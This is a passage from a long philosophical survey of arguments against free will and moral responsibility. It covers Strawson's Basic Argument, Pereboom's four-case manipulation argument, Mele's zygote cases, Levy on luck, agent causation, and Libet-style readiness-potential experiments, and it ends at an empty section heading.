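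Hartman offers a more constructive alternative in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. He thinks responsibility emerges by degrees. A child who has just become able to understand and act on moral reasons is slightly responsible for what she does. Her actions shape her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for that too, then more responsible for what she does next, until she is a fully responsible adult. The regress never starts, because her earliest responsible act doesn't have to inherit its responsibility from an earlier one.

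Hartman's account fits the way parents treat children of different ages, but it doesn't explain why the child deserves any blame for that earliest act, given that she chose neither her abilities nor her wishes. Strawson doesn't fully justify his position on this point either. As Hartman notes, Strawson offers no real argument for step 3 beyond the claim that ordinary people implicitly accept it, and they seem to be of two minds. For example, each of two citizens would stop to help a beggar if he had been well brought up, but only one was, and he is the one who stops. Most of us praise him for it, even though his upbringing was a matter of luck. Yet we are also somewhat inclined to think that luck should make no difference to what a person deserves. The Basic Argument should convince people in whom the second reaction is much stronger, but it can't compel the rest.

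### Deserving heaven or hell

Strawson explains "true" responsibility as the kind that would make sense of the idea that God could justly reward some people with eternal bliss and punish others with eternal torment. This looks like an absurdly high standard to apply to 100 crowns. Someone can think that the customer deserved a sharp word from the waiter and that nobody could deserve hell. If Strawson has shown only that nobody deserves hell, his argument poses little threat to ordinary blame. Even Neil Levy, another sceptic, has criticised the comparison.

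Strawson's defenders answer that the story of heaven and hell is only an illustration. Strawson later gave a plainer definition, on which a person has ultimate responsibility if punishing or rewarding her could be fair without any practical justification. This is essentially basic desert, and it doesn't depend on the size of the punishment. All ten steps of the argument would read the same if a sharp word replaced eternal torment. Hartman accepts this and leaves heaven and hell out of his own criticism.

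Hartman has a better version of the complaint, against the demand for self-creation. To be the cause of herself, the customer would have to perform some act that made her responsible for who she is, and she would already have to be responsible for who she is when she performed it. That would be a contradiction even if she lived for ever. Hartman doubts that anyone ever believed in a kind of responsibility that required this. Strawson agrees that hardly anybody consciously has self-creation in mind, but he thinks their belief requires it. He could be right, since people often fail to notice what their beliefs commit them to, but he would need an argument that the commitment is there, and that brings the dispute back to step 3.

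### Rewinding history

A libertarian can try to stop the regress at a choice that nothing earlier had settled, but such a choice looks like luck. Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will, gave this worry its best-known form in 2000. In his thought experiment, Alice has to decide between lying and telling the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. God then returns the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in shortly before her decision and lets it run again. In a passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, counting the original run. Anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. Since the original run began in the same state, its outcome seems to have been a matter of chance too.

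William James imagined the same walk home twice, once by Divinity Avenue and once by Oxford Street, to show what an open future would be like. Van Inwagen imagined a thousand repetitions in much the same thought experiment, which makes an open future look like a coin toss. He still believed in free will, but concluded that it is a mystery.

Mark Balaguer, a libertarian, is less troubled by the replays. He says that in each one the person still makes the choice, consciously and for her own reasons, and that nobody torn between two options could have more control than that. The replays show that nothing before Alice's choice fixed it, as libertarians require, but not that something other than Alice made it. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that this is not enough, because libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish an undetermined choice from an openly randomised outcome that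 nobody would count as free.

Robert Kane has tried to draw that distinction. He thinks the undetermined choices that matter are those in which a person struggles, typically between duty and desire. His example is a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to work and can either stop to help or hurry on. She makes an effort of will whose outcome is undetermined. Either way, the explanation lies in her own character, motives and effort, such as her conscience if she stops or her ambition if she doesn't. A coin toss has no such explanation. Kane adds that people form their characters through these struggles, and can then also be responsible for later acts that flow from their character without any struggle. For the customer in Brno, the moments that counted would be those in her year of effort when she very nearly kept something that wasn't hers.

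Kane explains well why either outcome would belong to the businesswoman. He has more difficulty explaining why she did one thing rather than the other, since her conscience and her ambition were both present in every replay. Strawson asks why she isn't merely lucky if her effort happens to turn out well.

Pereboom's *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* argues against any libertarian who thinks that only events cause decisions. Suppose that an agent's moral and selfish motives are equally strong, so that each of two decisions has a probability of one half. All the causal influences on her decision are in place, but they don't settle which decision she makes. Since nothing else has any causal influence, she has no role in settling it either. This is the sense in which the agent disappears, and it means that she lacks the control that basic desert requires.

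Clarke replies that making the decision settles the matter. Pereboom thinks this is true only in the sense that once a decision has occurred, it is a fact that it occurred. He uses "settling" to mean a kind of control, which for the libertarians he is discussing means causing. Mele also rejects the objection in *On Pereboom's Disappearing Agent Argument* (2017). He has pointed out that people, not events, make decisions, just as a basketball player, not his beliefs and intentions, sinks free throws. Pereboom accepts that way of talking. But a libertarian who believes that all causes are events still has to say which events made the difference, and in the case of the torn businesswoman no remaining events could have made it.

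### Levy's two kinds of luck

Levy's book *Hard Luck* (2011) uses luck to argue against compatibilists as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines luck in two ways. An event, such as winning a lottery, is a matter of luck for a person if it matters to her, she has no direct control over it, and it would have failed to happen in many of the ways things could easily have gone. A trait, such as genius, is a matter of luck if it meets the first two conditions and enough of the people with whom we compare her lack it. Neither definition mentions determinism. Even if a lottery machine is deterministic, the winner is still lucky, because a slightly different push would have brought up other numbers.

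According to the argument, every morally significant act is subject to luck in the person's character, luck at the moment of choice, or both. Each kind of luck takes away moral responsibility, so nobody is morally responsible for any such act.

A compatibilist might answer that adults have had time to take charge of the character they began with, as the customer seems to have done in her year of self-improvement. Levy writes that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck," and would argue that the customer's efforts that year also depended on luck. She started because she is the sort of person who feels shame, which was luck in her character. If she nearly gave up one evening, and carried on only because she happened to be in a good mood and the right thought occurred to her, that was luck at the moment of choice.

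Other compatibilists say the history of a person's character is irrelevant, and that she is responsible if, for example, she identifies with the desires she acts on. Levy replies that she must also understand what she is doing, and that whether she does is often a matter of luck too. Nobody would blame a sixteenth-century surgeon for operating with unwashed hands, because germ theory did not yet exist. Levy thinks many wrongdoers are in a similar position, acting reasonably given values they don't know are mistaken. This may excuse many people, but probably not the customer, who knew whose money it was.

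Hartman's objection to Strawson applies equally to Levy's claim that luck in character takes away responsibility. Hartman thinks people find such claims plausible because they generalise from terrible cases, such as Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, brings him up to share his values. Most of us think JoJo is at most partly to blame for later having people tortured. In Hartman's view, this is because his upbringing damaged his ability to appreciate moral reasons. But people who have that ability also owe it to luck, since nobody can freely choose to acquire the powers that free choice requires. It would be odd if the luck that makes responsibility possible also destroyed it. Hartman adds that many other traits neither supply the ability nor damage it, and he sees no reason why they should excuse anyone.

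Hartman and Levy define luck differently. Hartman counts anything beyond a person's control, whereas Levy counts a trait only if it is uncommon enough in the relevant group or could easily have been absent. Most adults can appreciate moral reasons, so Levy need not call that ability luck. Ordinary traits that vary from person to person are harder for him, because he has to say that being somewhat greedier than her neighbours excuses the customer in the same way that JoJo's childhood excuses JoJo. A sceptic will agree, because neither of them chose to be that way. Hartman will say that only JoJo's ability to act well was impaired. They disagree about whether the lack of a choice is itself an excuse, which was also the disagreement about step 3.

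### Agent causation

Some libertarians respond to the luck objection by denying that only events are causes. On their view, called agent causation, the businesswoman *herself* causes her decision, and she is a thing that lasts through time, not an event. Her reasons influence her, but nothing determines which decision she causes. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century, and Timothy O'Connor is a recent defender.

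Strawson thinks that appealing to agent causation does not solve the problem. Whatever the self decides, it decides because of the way it is, or else partly by chance, and so the regress begins again. Pereboom thinks that an agent cause would settle which decision occurs, and that she might have the control that basic desert requires. But he thinks we have good reason to doubt that people are agent causes of this sort.

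Part of the reason comes from physics. When the businesswoman decides to stop, her decision changes something in her brain and moves her foot to the brake. If the laws of physics are deterministic, they entail what every particle in her foot will do. Undetermined decisions like hers would then either break those laws or happen to agree with them every time, a coincidence Pereboom finds too wild to believe.

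Quantum mechanics doesn't remove the difficulty. If the physical part of an action has a probability of 0.32 according to the laws, we should expect about 3,200 such actions in 10,000 cases. If the cases are independent, the total will fall outside the range from 3,100 to 3,300 only about 3% of the time. But if agent causes settle each case freely, nothing obliges them to choose these actions 32% of the time, so a total near 3,200 would be another wild coincidence. A defender who says that people's reasons set the odds and that people choose within them would still have to explain why thousands of separate choices, each free to go either way, keep so closely to the odds.

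A defender could instead accept that free choices depart from what physics predicts, but Pereboom's other complaint is that there is no evidence that they do. Shoemaker, in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a review of Pereboom's 2014 book of that name, agrees that physics offers hardly any support for the idea that people are agent causes. The experience of acting is no evidence that nothing determined you, either. When you raise your arm, it feels as though *you* raise it, and not as though a wish inside you does. But Pereboom notes that a person could cause her actions in this sense while earlier events determined her to cause them.

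Pereboom's conclusion is weaker than Strawson's. He allows that agent causation may be coherent, and better evidence could in principle count in its favour.

### Hard incompatibilism, with one step missing

Pereboom's hard incompatibilism works by elimination. Caruso (2014) summarises the case, which covers every way in which a decision might come about:

| How the decision comes about | Why the person lacks free will, according to Pereboom |
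|---|---|
| Events cause it without determining it | Nothing about her settles which decision occurs |
| Nothing causes it | Those who hold this view say that she makes the decision happen, which sounds like causing it; if it isn't, they have not explained her control |
| She causes it herself, and nothing determines her to | This might give her free will, but physics gives us reason to doubt that anyone has such a power |
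| Factors beyond her control determine it | This needs a separate argument |

The last row is the case against compatibilism, the view that most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey chose. The Basic Argument and Levy's argument would both supply that case, but only for someone who already agrees that people cannot deserve blame for acting on a character they did not choose. The consequence argument is also little use to Pereboom here, because it concludes that determinism would take away the ability to do otherwise, and he agrees with Frankfurt that a person can deserve blame without that ability. He relies instead on four cases about a murderer called Plum, beginning with one in which neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain.

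## The manipulation argument, 1995 to the present

Derk Pereboom published the first version of his cases about Plum in 1995 and has revised them several times since. They target compatibilists, so he starts by giving Plum everything that leading compatibilists say free will requires.

### What compatibilists ask for

Hobbes and Hume thought free will required little more than the ability to do what one wants without hindrance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) points out that this is too little, because a person having a psychotic hallucination may be doing exactly what she wants. Later compatibilists have looked for some feature of healthy decision-making that could exist even if determinism is true.

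In 1971 Harry Frankfurt suggested that people act of their own free will when they act on a desire that they want to be moved by. Suppose two addicts cannot help taking a drug they crave. One hates his craving and wants to resist it, while the other welcomes it. In Frankfurt's view, only the second takes the drug of his own free will, though he is just as unable to stop.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that led to the act responds to reasons. If Frank Zappa is playing the banjo but would switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked, his playing responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require that the same process would have led him to act differently if his reasons had been different, even if he could not have stopped in the actual circumstances. They also require that the process be his own, which depends partly on how he came to have it. R. Jay Wallace requires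 that a person be able to understand moral reasons and control their behaviour in light of them.

The Brno customer who kept the extra 100 crowns could meet all these conditions. Suppose she was content to want the money, would have returned it if the waiter had looked worried, and understood that it wasn't hers. Then she can deserve blame on any of these accounts, even if the state of the world in 1900 made her choice inevitable.

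### Four cases of Professor Plum

In each of Pereboom's cases, Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons and meets the compatibilists' conditions. He endorses his desire to kill her, and the desire is not irresistible. He would have decided differently if his reasons had been different in certain ways. He is often selfish, but he sometimes acts on moral reasons when he has little to gain by ignoring them.

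In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. As Pereboom describes it in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, they press a button just before Plum begins to think about what to do, which makes his reasoning strongly selfish. They know this will ensure that he decides to kill White. If they had not pressed the button, he would not have killed her.

In Case 2, the neuroscientists cannot control Plum directly, but they created him and programmed him at the start of his life to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time. Years later, his programming and circumstances make his decision to commit murder inevitable. In Case 3, Plum's family and community take the place of the neuroscientists. They rigorously trained him to be selfish when he was too young to prevent or change it. In Case 4, determinism is true and Plum had a normal upbringing. He is just as selfish,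 and his reasons and circumstances again make the murder inevitable.

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible, in the basic desert sense, in Case 1. He then argues that no step from one case to the next changes anything that matters. It should make no difference whether the scientists do their work a minute before the murder or decades before, and a strict upbringing also programs a person, only more slowly. The step to Case 4 is the hardest because nobody in that case has shaped Plum on purpose. William Lycan had suggested that people are unfree when they are someone else's puppets, which would excuse Plum in the earlier cases but not in Case 4.

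Pereboom answers by imagining a machine that arises by chance, with no designer, and affects Plum's brain just as the scientists did. Plum seems no more responsible than before. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible is that his act results from a deterministic process that goes back to factors beyond his control, which is equally true in Case 4. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, thinks the appeal to the best explanation is unnecessary, because the same verdict applies to all the cases if there is no relevant difference between them.

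De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the pattern that this argument shares with many others:

1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for what he does.
2. No relevant difference separates him from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

It follows that ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do either, so compatibilism is false.

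### Ernie and the goddess

Many compatibilists think that Plum's history excuses him. On their view, whether someone is responsible depends on how he came to be the way he is, as well as on what he is like now. Two cases by Alfred Mele, who takes no side on compatibilism, support this view. Chuck enjoys killing, and when he was younger he deliberately trained himself out of his last misgivings about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and give her Chuck's. The next day she calmly plans and carries out a neighbour's murder. She now has much the same values as Chuck, yet many people would blame only him. A compatibilist can explain this by saying that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to examine her new values.

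That explanation does not apply to Mele's 2006 case of Ernie. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From the laws and exact state of her deterministic universe, she works out which zygote would grow into a man who will bring the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary, and it becomes Ernie. Nobody interferes with his mind, and he has the same opportunity to examine his values as anyone else in a deterministic world. So if he is not responsible for what he does thirty years later, bypassing cannot be the reason.

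Mele adds Bernie, who is just like Ernie and does the same thing, but whom no goddess planned. According to a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Mele thinks a compatibilist should hold both men responsible rather than excuse Ernie and blame Bernie. Fischer agrees. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he considers a couple who conceive Ernie with specific intentions, and finds those intentions completely irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for what he does as an adult. An incompatibilist can accept that the creators' intentions are irrelevant but conclude that neither Ernie nor Bernie is responsible.

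In Patrick Todd's version, Ernie's creator is God, who knows from the beginning that Ernie will murder a man called Jones. It would be very odd for God to blame Ernie for the murder, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. Matt King replies that if this were the explanation, it would be just as odd for Jones's family to blame Ernie, yet the oddness seems to have something to do with God in particular.

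### Reasoning backwards from Case 4

A compatibilist can insist that Plum is responsible even in Case 1. Frankfurt defended this kind of view. He wrote that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and that the person would then be responsible for acting on it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

Michael McKenna tried to make this easier to accept in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). He starts with Case 4. An open-minded person who hears about a selfish man in a deterministic world has no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible, because that is the question in dispute, so she should leave it open. But Pereboom says that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. By his own reasoning, she should also leave it open whether Plum is responsible in Cases 3, 2 and 1.

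McKenna is right that the comparisons between cases let us apply a verdict about Case 1 to Case 4, or the reverse. But someone who is undecided about Case 4 has no verdict to apply to Case 1. If Plum then strikes her as clearly blameless in Case 1, she has learned something, and her earlier indecision is no reason to doubt it.

McKenna therefore needs a reason to distrust the reaction to Case 1. He suggests that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary life and may not be reliable about remote-controlled brains. He also notes that real people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, for example when they become parents or convert to a religion, and we do not usually stop holding them responsible. This second point is stronger than the first, but the comparison is imperfect, because a convert has usually had some chance to think about her new beliefs as she acquired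 them, while Plum had no chance to think about the button. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, calls the opposing intuition attractive but still resists it.

McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson also ask readers to look at the decision from Plum's point of view. Even if he knew about the button, he would have to weigh his reasons and choose. Moore argues against giving this point of view so much weight. A sceptic can accept that Plum has to deliberate and still deny that he deserves blame for the result.

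Perhaps readers excuse Plum only because they are angry with the neuroscientists. A case with no manipulator can test this. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values overnight. If she too seems blameless when she kills her neighbour, anger at a manipulator cannot be the explanation.

Todd argues that an incompatibilist need not say that Ernie is blameless, only that his origin makes him *less* blameworthy. If nothing relevant separates him from Bernie, determinism makes everyone less blameworthy, which Todd thinks compatibilists cannot accept. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that compatibilists can accept this. Their reply seems logically correct, since a person who deserves less blame still deserves some, but a compatibilist who gives it concedes part of the sceptic's case.

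### Looking for a difference

Other compatibilists agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 and look for a difference between him and ordinary people. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, found a fault in an earlier version of the case, where the neuroscientists directly produced Plum's every state from moment to moment. If Plum still controls his own behaviour, their interference is harmless and he may well be responsible. If the neuroscientists control it, he does not meet the compatibilists' conditions, so his lack of responsibility is not evidence against those conditions.

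Pereboom replaced the constant control with a single press of a button. He compares its effect to hearing that one's team has lost, which can make a person more selfish for a while but still leaves the decision to that person. Matheson thinks Pereboom conceded too easily and weakened his argument.

The new version also needed revision. Fischer worried that readers might imagine Plum acting on an irresistible urge. Pereboom therefore specifies that the scientists give Plum exactly 15 "egoistic strength units", the least that will ensure the murder. If Plum had just heard that he was getting an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units to ensure the murder, so with 15 the same reasoning would have led him to spare White. Eddy Nahmias objected that scientists intent on a murder would have given Plum more units, whereas nothing in an ordinary deterministic world adjusts itself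 to secure a particular result. Pereboom replied that the scientists' equipment cannot produce more than 15.

When a compatibilist names a condition that the manipulated agent fails to meet, the standard incompatibilist reply is to redesign the case so that the agent meets it. But each change makes Plum, Pereboom's manipulated agent, more like an ordinary man in a bad mood, which makes it less obvious that he deserves no blame. Pereboom seems aware of this, since he twice reminds readers whose intuitions might waver that the scientists had correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the decision to kill.

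In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) argues that even in the revised Case 1, Plum does not really make a decision. A person does something intentionally only if her reasons cause it in the right way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

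An intention also produces its result in the wrong way when it works through another person's decisions. In an example of Christopher Peacocke's, a neurophysiologist detects what a man intends to do and decides to produce the matching nerve impulses himself. The man's body then moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist is in control. Buckareff thinks the neuroscientists control Plum in the same way. Plum intends to make up his mind, and they ensure that he decides on murder. In Case 4 nobody intervenes between his intention and his decision, so he acts intentionally whether or not determinism is true.

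Buckareff says that hearing about a lost match is different because nobody is using the news to guarantee a particular decision. But suppose an enemy of White who knows Plum extremely well tells him the score at just the right moment, certain that it will lead him to commit the murder. Plum still seems to make the decision himself, so another person's plan to guarantee the outcome cannot be enough to destroy his agency. The direct intervention in his brain would have to matter as well. Pereboom's accidental machine also acts directly on Plum's brain, but nobody planned it, and Buckareff's explanation does not obviously cover that case.

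Buckareff concedes that Pereboom could restart the argument from Case 2, but thinks the argument's intuitive force comes from Case 1. Ernie's case is a good test of this, because Diana does all her work before he has a mind to interfere with. If someone finds Ernie blameless, that judgment does not depend on Case 1.

Stephen Kearns raises a more general problem. If the manipulation excuses Plum, ordinary people do not have his excuse. If something else excuses him, the incompatibilist should be able to describe someone in a deterministic world who seems blameless without having been manipulated, but the examples Kearns tries do not produce that reaction. Pereboom can answer that manipulation reveals something people overlook in ordinary cases. Kearns suspects, in effect, that we are reacting only to the manipulation itself.

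### Manipulation without determinism

The manipulated person need not live in a deterministic world. De Marco and Cyr adapt another of Mele's cases, about a kind woman called Paru who dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Psychologists change her values overnight, as they changed Sally's. The next day, given the same past and laws of nature, she might choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter.

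Paru could have done otherwise in the sense that many libertarians care about, so if she is still not to blame, determinism cannot be what excuses her. King argues that a libertarian who uses Sally or Plum against compatibilists therefore needs an explanation that also covers Paru. If the explanation is that Paru was manipulated, compatibilists can say the same about Plum. If it is that none of these people is the true source of what they do, the libertarian needs an account of sources that rules out everyone in a deterministic world but not everyone in an indeterministic one, and compatibilists have no reason to accept such an account. The libertarian also can't appeal to Paru's lack of a decent option, because King has a version in which the manipulated person could also have chosen well.

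Libertarians are better placed to answer cases in which someone designs a person from the start. Cyr's *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* offers a modified case meant to threaten every libertarian account. But De Marco and Cyr admit that it is hard to describe a designed person who meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems blameless. This is probably because a goddess who leaves Ernie's choice open has not settled what he will do.

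Paru's case may help sceptics, who do not need to defend free will against manipulation arguments. Pereboom can say that Plum, Sally and Paru are all blameless because their decisions come from factors beyond their control, whether or not chance is involved. He would then have to change his explanation of the Plum cases, since he traced Plum's blamelessness to a *deterministic* process.

Mickelson, who earlier published as Demetriou, develops a version of the argument in which Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself. He would not have created himself even if the laws of nature were indeterministic. On this reading, Mele's story supports the view that free will is impossible rather than the view that determinism would take it away. This makes the argument close to Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, with the same weak point, the demand for self-creation.

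### When intuitions differ

Pereboom says his argument is "not rationally coercive". He hopes readers will find Plum blameless, and he can ask them not to give special weight to their reactions to ordinary cases. But if a compatibilist considers the cases carefully and still thinks Plum is responsible, he does not claim that she is irrational. He expects the argument to most influence newcomers to the debate who have not taken a side. It has not produced agreement among professional philosophers. Most of them still chose compatibilism in the PhilPapers survey twenty-five years after Plum first appeared.

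Even if people disagree about the cases, anyone who finds no relevant difference between Ernie and Bernie has to treat them alike. Someone who thinks the Brno customer deserves blame in a deterministic world must therefore be willing to blame the customer just as much after learning that Diana assembled her as a zygote so that she would walk out with 100 crowns one evening in October 2019. If they are willing, the manipulation argument gives them no reason to change their mind. Otherwise, they have a reason to give up compatibilism, and if they also accept what Pereboom says about chance and agent causation, they become a hard incompatibilist.

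## The case from brain science and biology, 1983 to the present

Neuroscientists entered the free will debate in 1983, when the physiologist Benjamin Libet and three colleagues in San Francisco compared the timing of people's intentions with the timing of their brain activity. Many readers concluded that the brain makes a decision before the person knows about it, and that free will is therefore an illusion.

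### Libet's experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six students, though one had brain signals too weak to be of much use. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, waited for one full turn, and flicked her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. The researchers asked her not to plan the moment but to let the urge come by itself. Afterwards she reported where the spot had been when she first noticed that she wanted to move.

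Electrodes on the participant's forearm showed when the muscle became active. Others on her scalp picked up the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in voltage that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. Because the drift is hard to see in a single recording, the researchers aligned the recordings of 40 movements to the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
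|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planned movements | about 1,000 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, in series where every movement felt spontaneous | about 550 milliseconds |
| Student notices that she wants to move | about 200 milliseconds |
| Student notices that she is actually moving | about 85 milliseconds |

In the spontaneous series, the brain activity therefore began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention. The argument against free will needs several further assumptions:

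1. The readiness potential begins when the brain decides to move.
2. The reported time is when the person becomes aware of deciding.
3. If the brain has decided before she is aware of it, her conscious intention does not control the act.
4. What holds for flicks of the wrist holds for choices in general.

The third assumption is the easiest to reject, because an intention could be a consequence of earlier brain activity and still cause what follows, just as a burning fuse is lit by a match and still causes the explosion. Haggard and Libet wrote that if the intention came after the start of the readiness potential, "conscious free will cannot exist", because the intention would be a consequence of brain activity rather than its cause. The timing is alarming only to someone who expects the mind to start the brain's activity from outside. Libet (1999) described the traditional view that way,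 with conscious will appearing first and commanding the brain, but compatibilists don't need that view.

*Free will beyond confusion* (2026) points out that Libet did not think he had disproved free will. The 200 milliseconds between the reported intention and the movement left time for a conscious veto, and some of his students said they had felt urges and suppressed them. Critics have asked why a veto should not also begin unconsciously. Libet and his colleagues also said their evidence did not rule out conscious control of acts that people deliberate about first.

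### Noise that looks like a decision

Later research has cast the most doubt on the first assumption. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued that the early part of the readiness potential might be only an urge, or the beginning of a process that leads to an intention. Averaging brain activity backwards from movements cannot settle this, because it leaves out every occasion when similar activity was not followed by a movement.

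Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that much of the ramp comes from random activity. They reasoned that a person told to move at no particular time, for no particular reason, has no evidence on which to base the decision. Her brain might instead raise its motor activity close to the threshold for moving and let random fluctuations do the rest. In their model, the activity x changes over a short time Δt by

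Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cε√Δt.

Here I is a constant push towards movement, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, c sets the strength of the noise, and ε is a new random number at each step. Typical settings are I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would rise to I/k = 0.22 and stay there, so the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.1 and eventually crosses the threshold.

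The readiness potential could arise from how researchers select and average their recordings, since they keep only the seconds that end in a movement. Suppose you recorded the water level in a choppy harbour and kept only the few seconds before each time the water reached a mark on the wall. The average of these recordings would rise smoothly to the mark, even if no single wave had risen that way. This is because the level just before each contact must have been fairly high, while the level much earlier could have been anything.

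Libet and his colleagues had considered a random model in 1983, but argued that something would still have to start pushing the activity towards the threshold when the readiness potential began, and that this would be the unconscious start of the act. In Schurger's model the push is there from the start of the trial, so nothing special happens when the readiness potential seems to begin. The ramp appears to have a beginning only because of the averaging. The brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is about when people say they felt the intention to move.

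The researchers chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and the same settings closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential (r² = 0.96). They also tested a new prediction, that if the activity was always fluctuating, people should respond faster to a signal when the activity was already near the threshold. In an experiment they called *Libetus interruptus*, people waited to move spontaneously, but an unpredictable click sometimes told them to press the button at once. As predicted, the fastest third of responses followed a more negative voltage in the half second before the click.

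Schurger and colleagues said that the readiness potential *could* reflect random activity, but that they had not proved it does. Some later findings are hard to explain as pure noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), brain recordings became more alike from one trial to the next before self-initiated actions, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome* (Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues, 2025), 36 people pressed a button whose effects were more predictable in some conditions than in others, and the potential contained traces of the expected effect, which random noise would not. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), however, cites work in which about a third of single trials showed a positive shift instead of a negative one, even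 though the person still moved. If people so often move without a negative shift, it is hard to see how that shift could be the brain's decision.

The readiness potential probably mixes preparation with noise. This undermines the claim that a person decides when the potential first becomes detectable, but it does little to support libertarians. If noise determines when a person moves, she controls the timing no better than she controls a coin toss. Schurger and his colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. She put the cup there because she wanted coffee, and random activity may determine only the exact moment she picks it up.

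### Asking people before they move

Libet's second assumption depends on people's ability to time their own intentions. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, trace his clock method to the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, whose contemporaries already knew that people reported events later when the pointer moved faster. In one early study, practice made these errors larger. People also tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was.

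Libet's own data give reason to doubt the times his students reported. They placed the start of their movements about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active, and the average reported time of intention ranged from 54 milliseconds before the movement in one series to 422 in another. Libet partly checked their accuracy by asking them to time faint pulses on the hand, which on average they placed only about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for that error makes the gap between brain activity and intention larger. Doubts about the clock are therefore not enough to reject his result, though nobody can check directly whether people time an intention as well as they time a pulse.

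An alternative is to interrupt people and ask whether they were about to move. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they wanted. If the students heard a tone first, they had to not press it and say whether they had already been preparing to move. Some pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone because it came too late for them to stop. The researchers grouped these trials separately.

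The researchers excluded four students who showed no visible readiness potential, then compared brain activity in the quarter second before the tone. It was much the same whether people said "yes" or "no". The data were about 11 times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference as under the alternative. A clear ramp did precede the failures to stop, and when the researchers mixed these trials with the "yes" answers, a ramp appeared before the "yes" answers too. This could explain why some earlier studies linked the readiness potential to awareness, since they may have included people who were already past the point of no return.

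A different signal, a drop in slow beta waves (12 to 20 cycles per second) over the motor cortex, did distinguish "yes" from "no" in the main analysis, but a second statistical method found no clear evidence either way. In the computer model that best matched the results, people's answers depended on their brain activity *after* the tone. If that is right, asking people about their awareness may help to produce it.

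Gavenas and colleagues take their findings as evidence against the idea that the potential begins with a definite event that people can report from then on. A defender of Libet could answer that Libet always thought the decision was unconscious, so a person who has unconsciously decided might well say "no". The experiment doesn't exclude a decision that is completely hidden from the person, but one would be hard to test for.

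A newer experiment, reported in Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard's *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026), points the other way. Fifty-one people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Tones sometimes interrupted them between words, and they said whether they had been about to type and, if so, which word. The researchers used the length of people's usual pauses to estimate when they would have typed the next word. By this estimate, conscious intentions arose more than a second before the action. Brain activity resembling the readiness potential was also stronger before tones that interrupted an intention.

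The two experiments may not contradict each other. A typist who has thought of "giraffe" has something definite to report, whereas a student waiting to press a space bar for no reason has very little. Huang and colleagues draw on a model in which people can report an intention at a lower threshold if someone asks, and notice it unprompted at a higher one. On this model, Libet's clock would have measured only the later stage. However, nobody can observe when an interrupted action would have happened, so an estimate based on typical pauses is less exact than a recorded movement.

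In a related model, people notice an intention at a lower level of brain activity than the point of no return, so Libet's veto is possible if the activity passes the first level but falls before reaching the second. It is uncertain what contributes to this activity. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, tested whether signals from the hand do by having 78 people put a hand in cold water before the clock task. The cold water did not affect when people formed intentions or moved.

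### From wrists to choices

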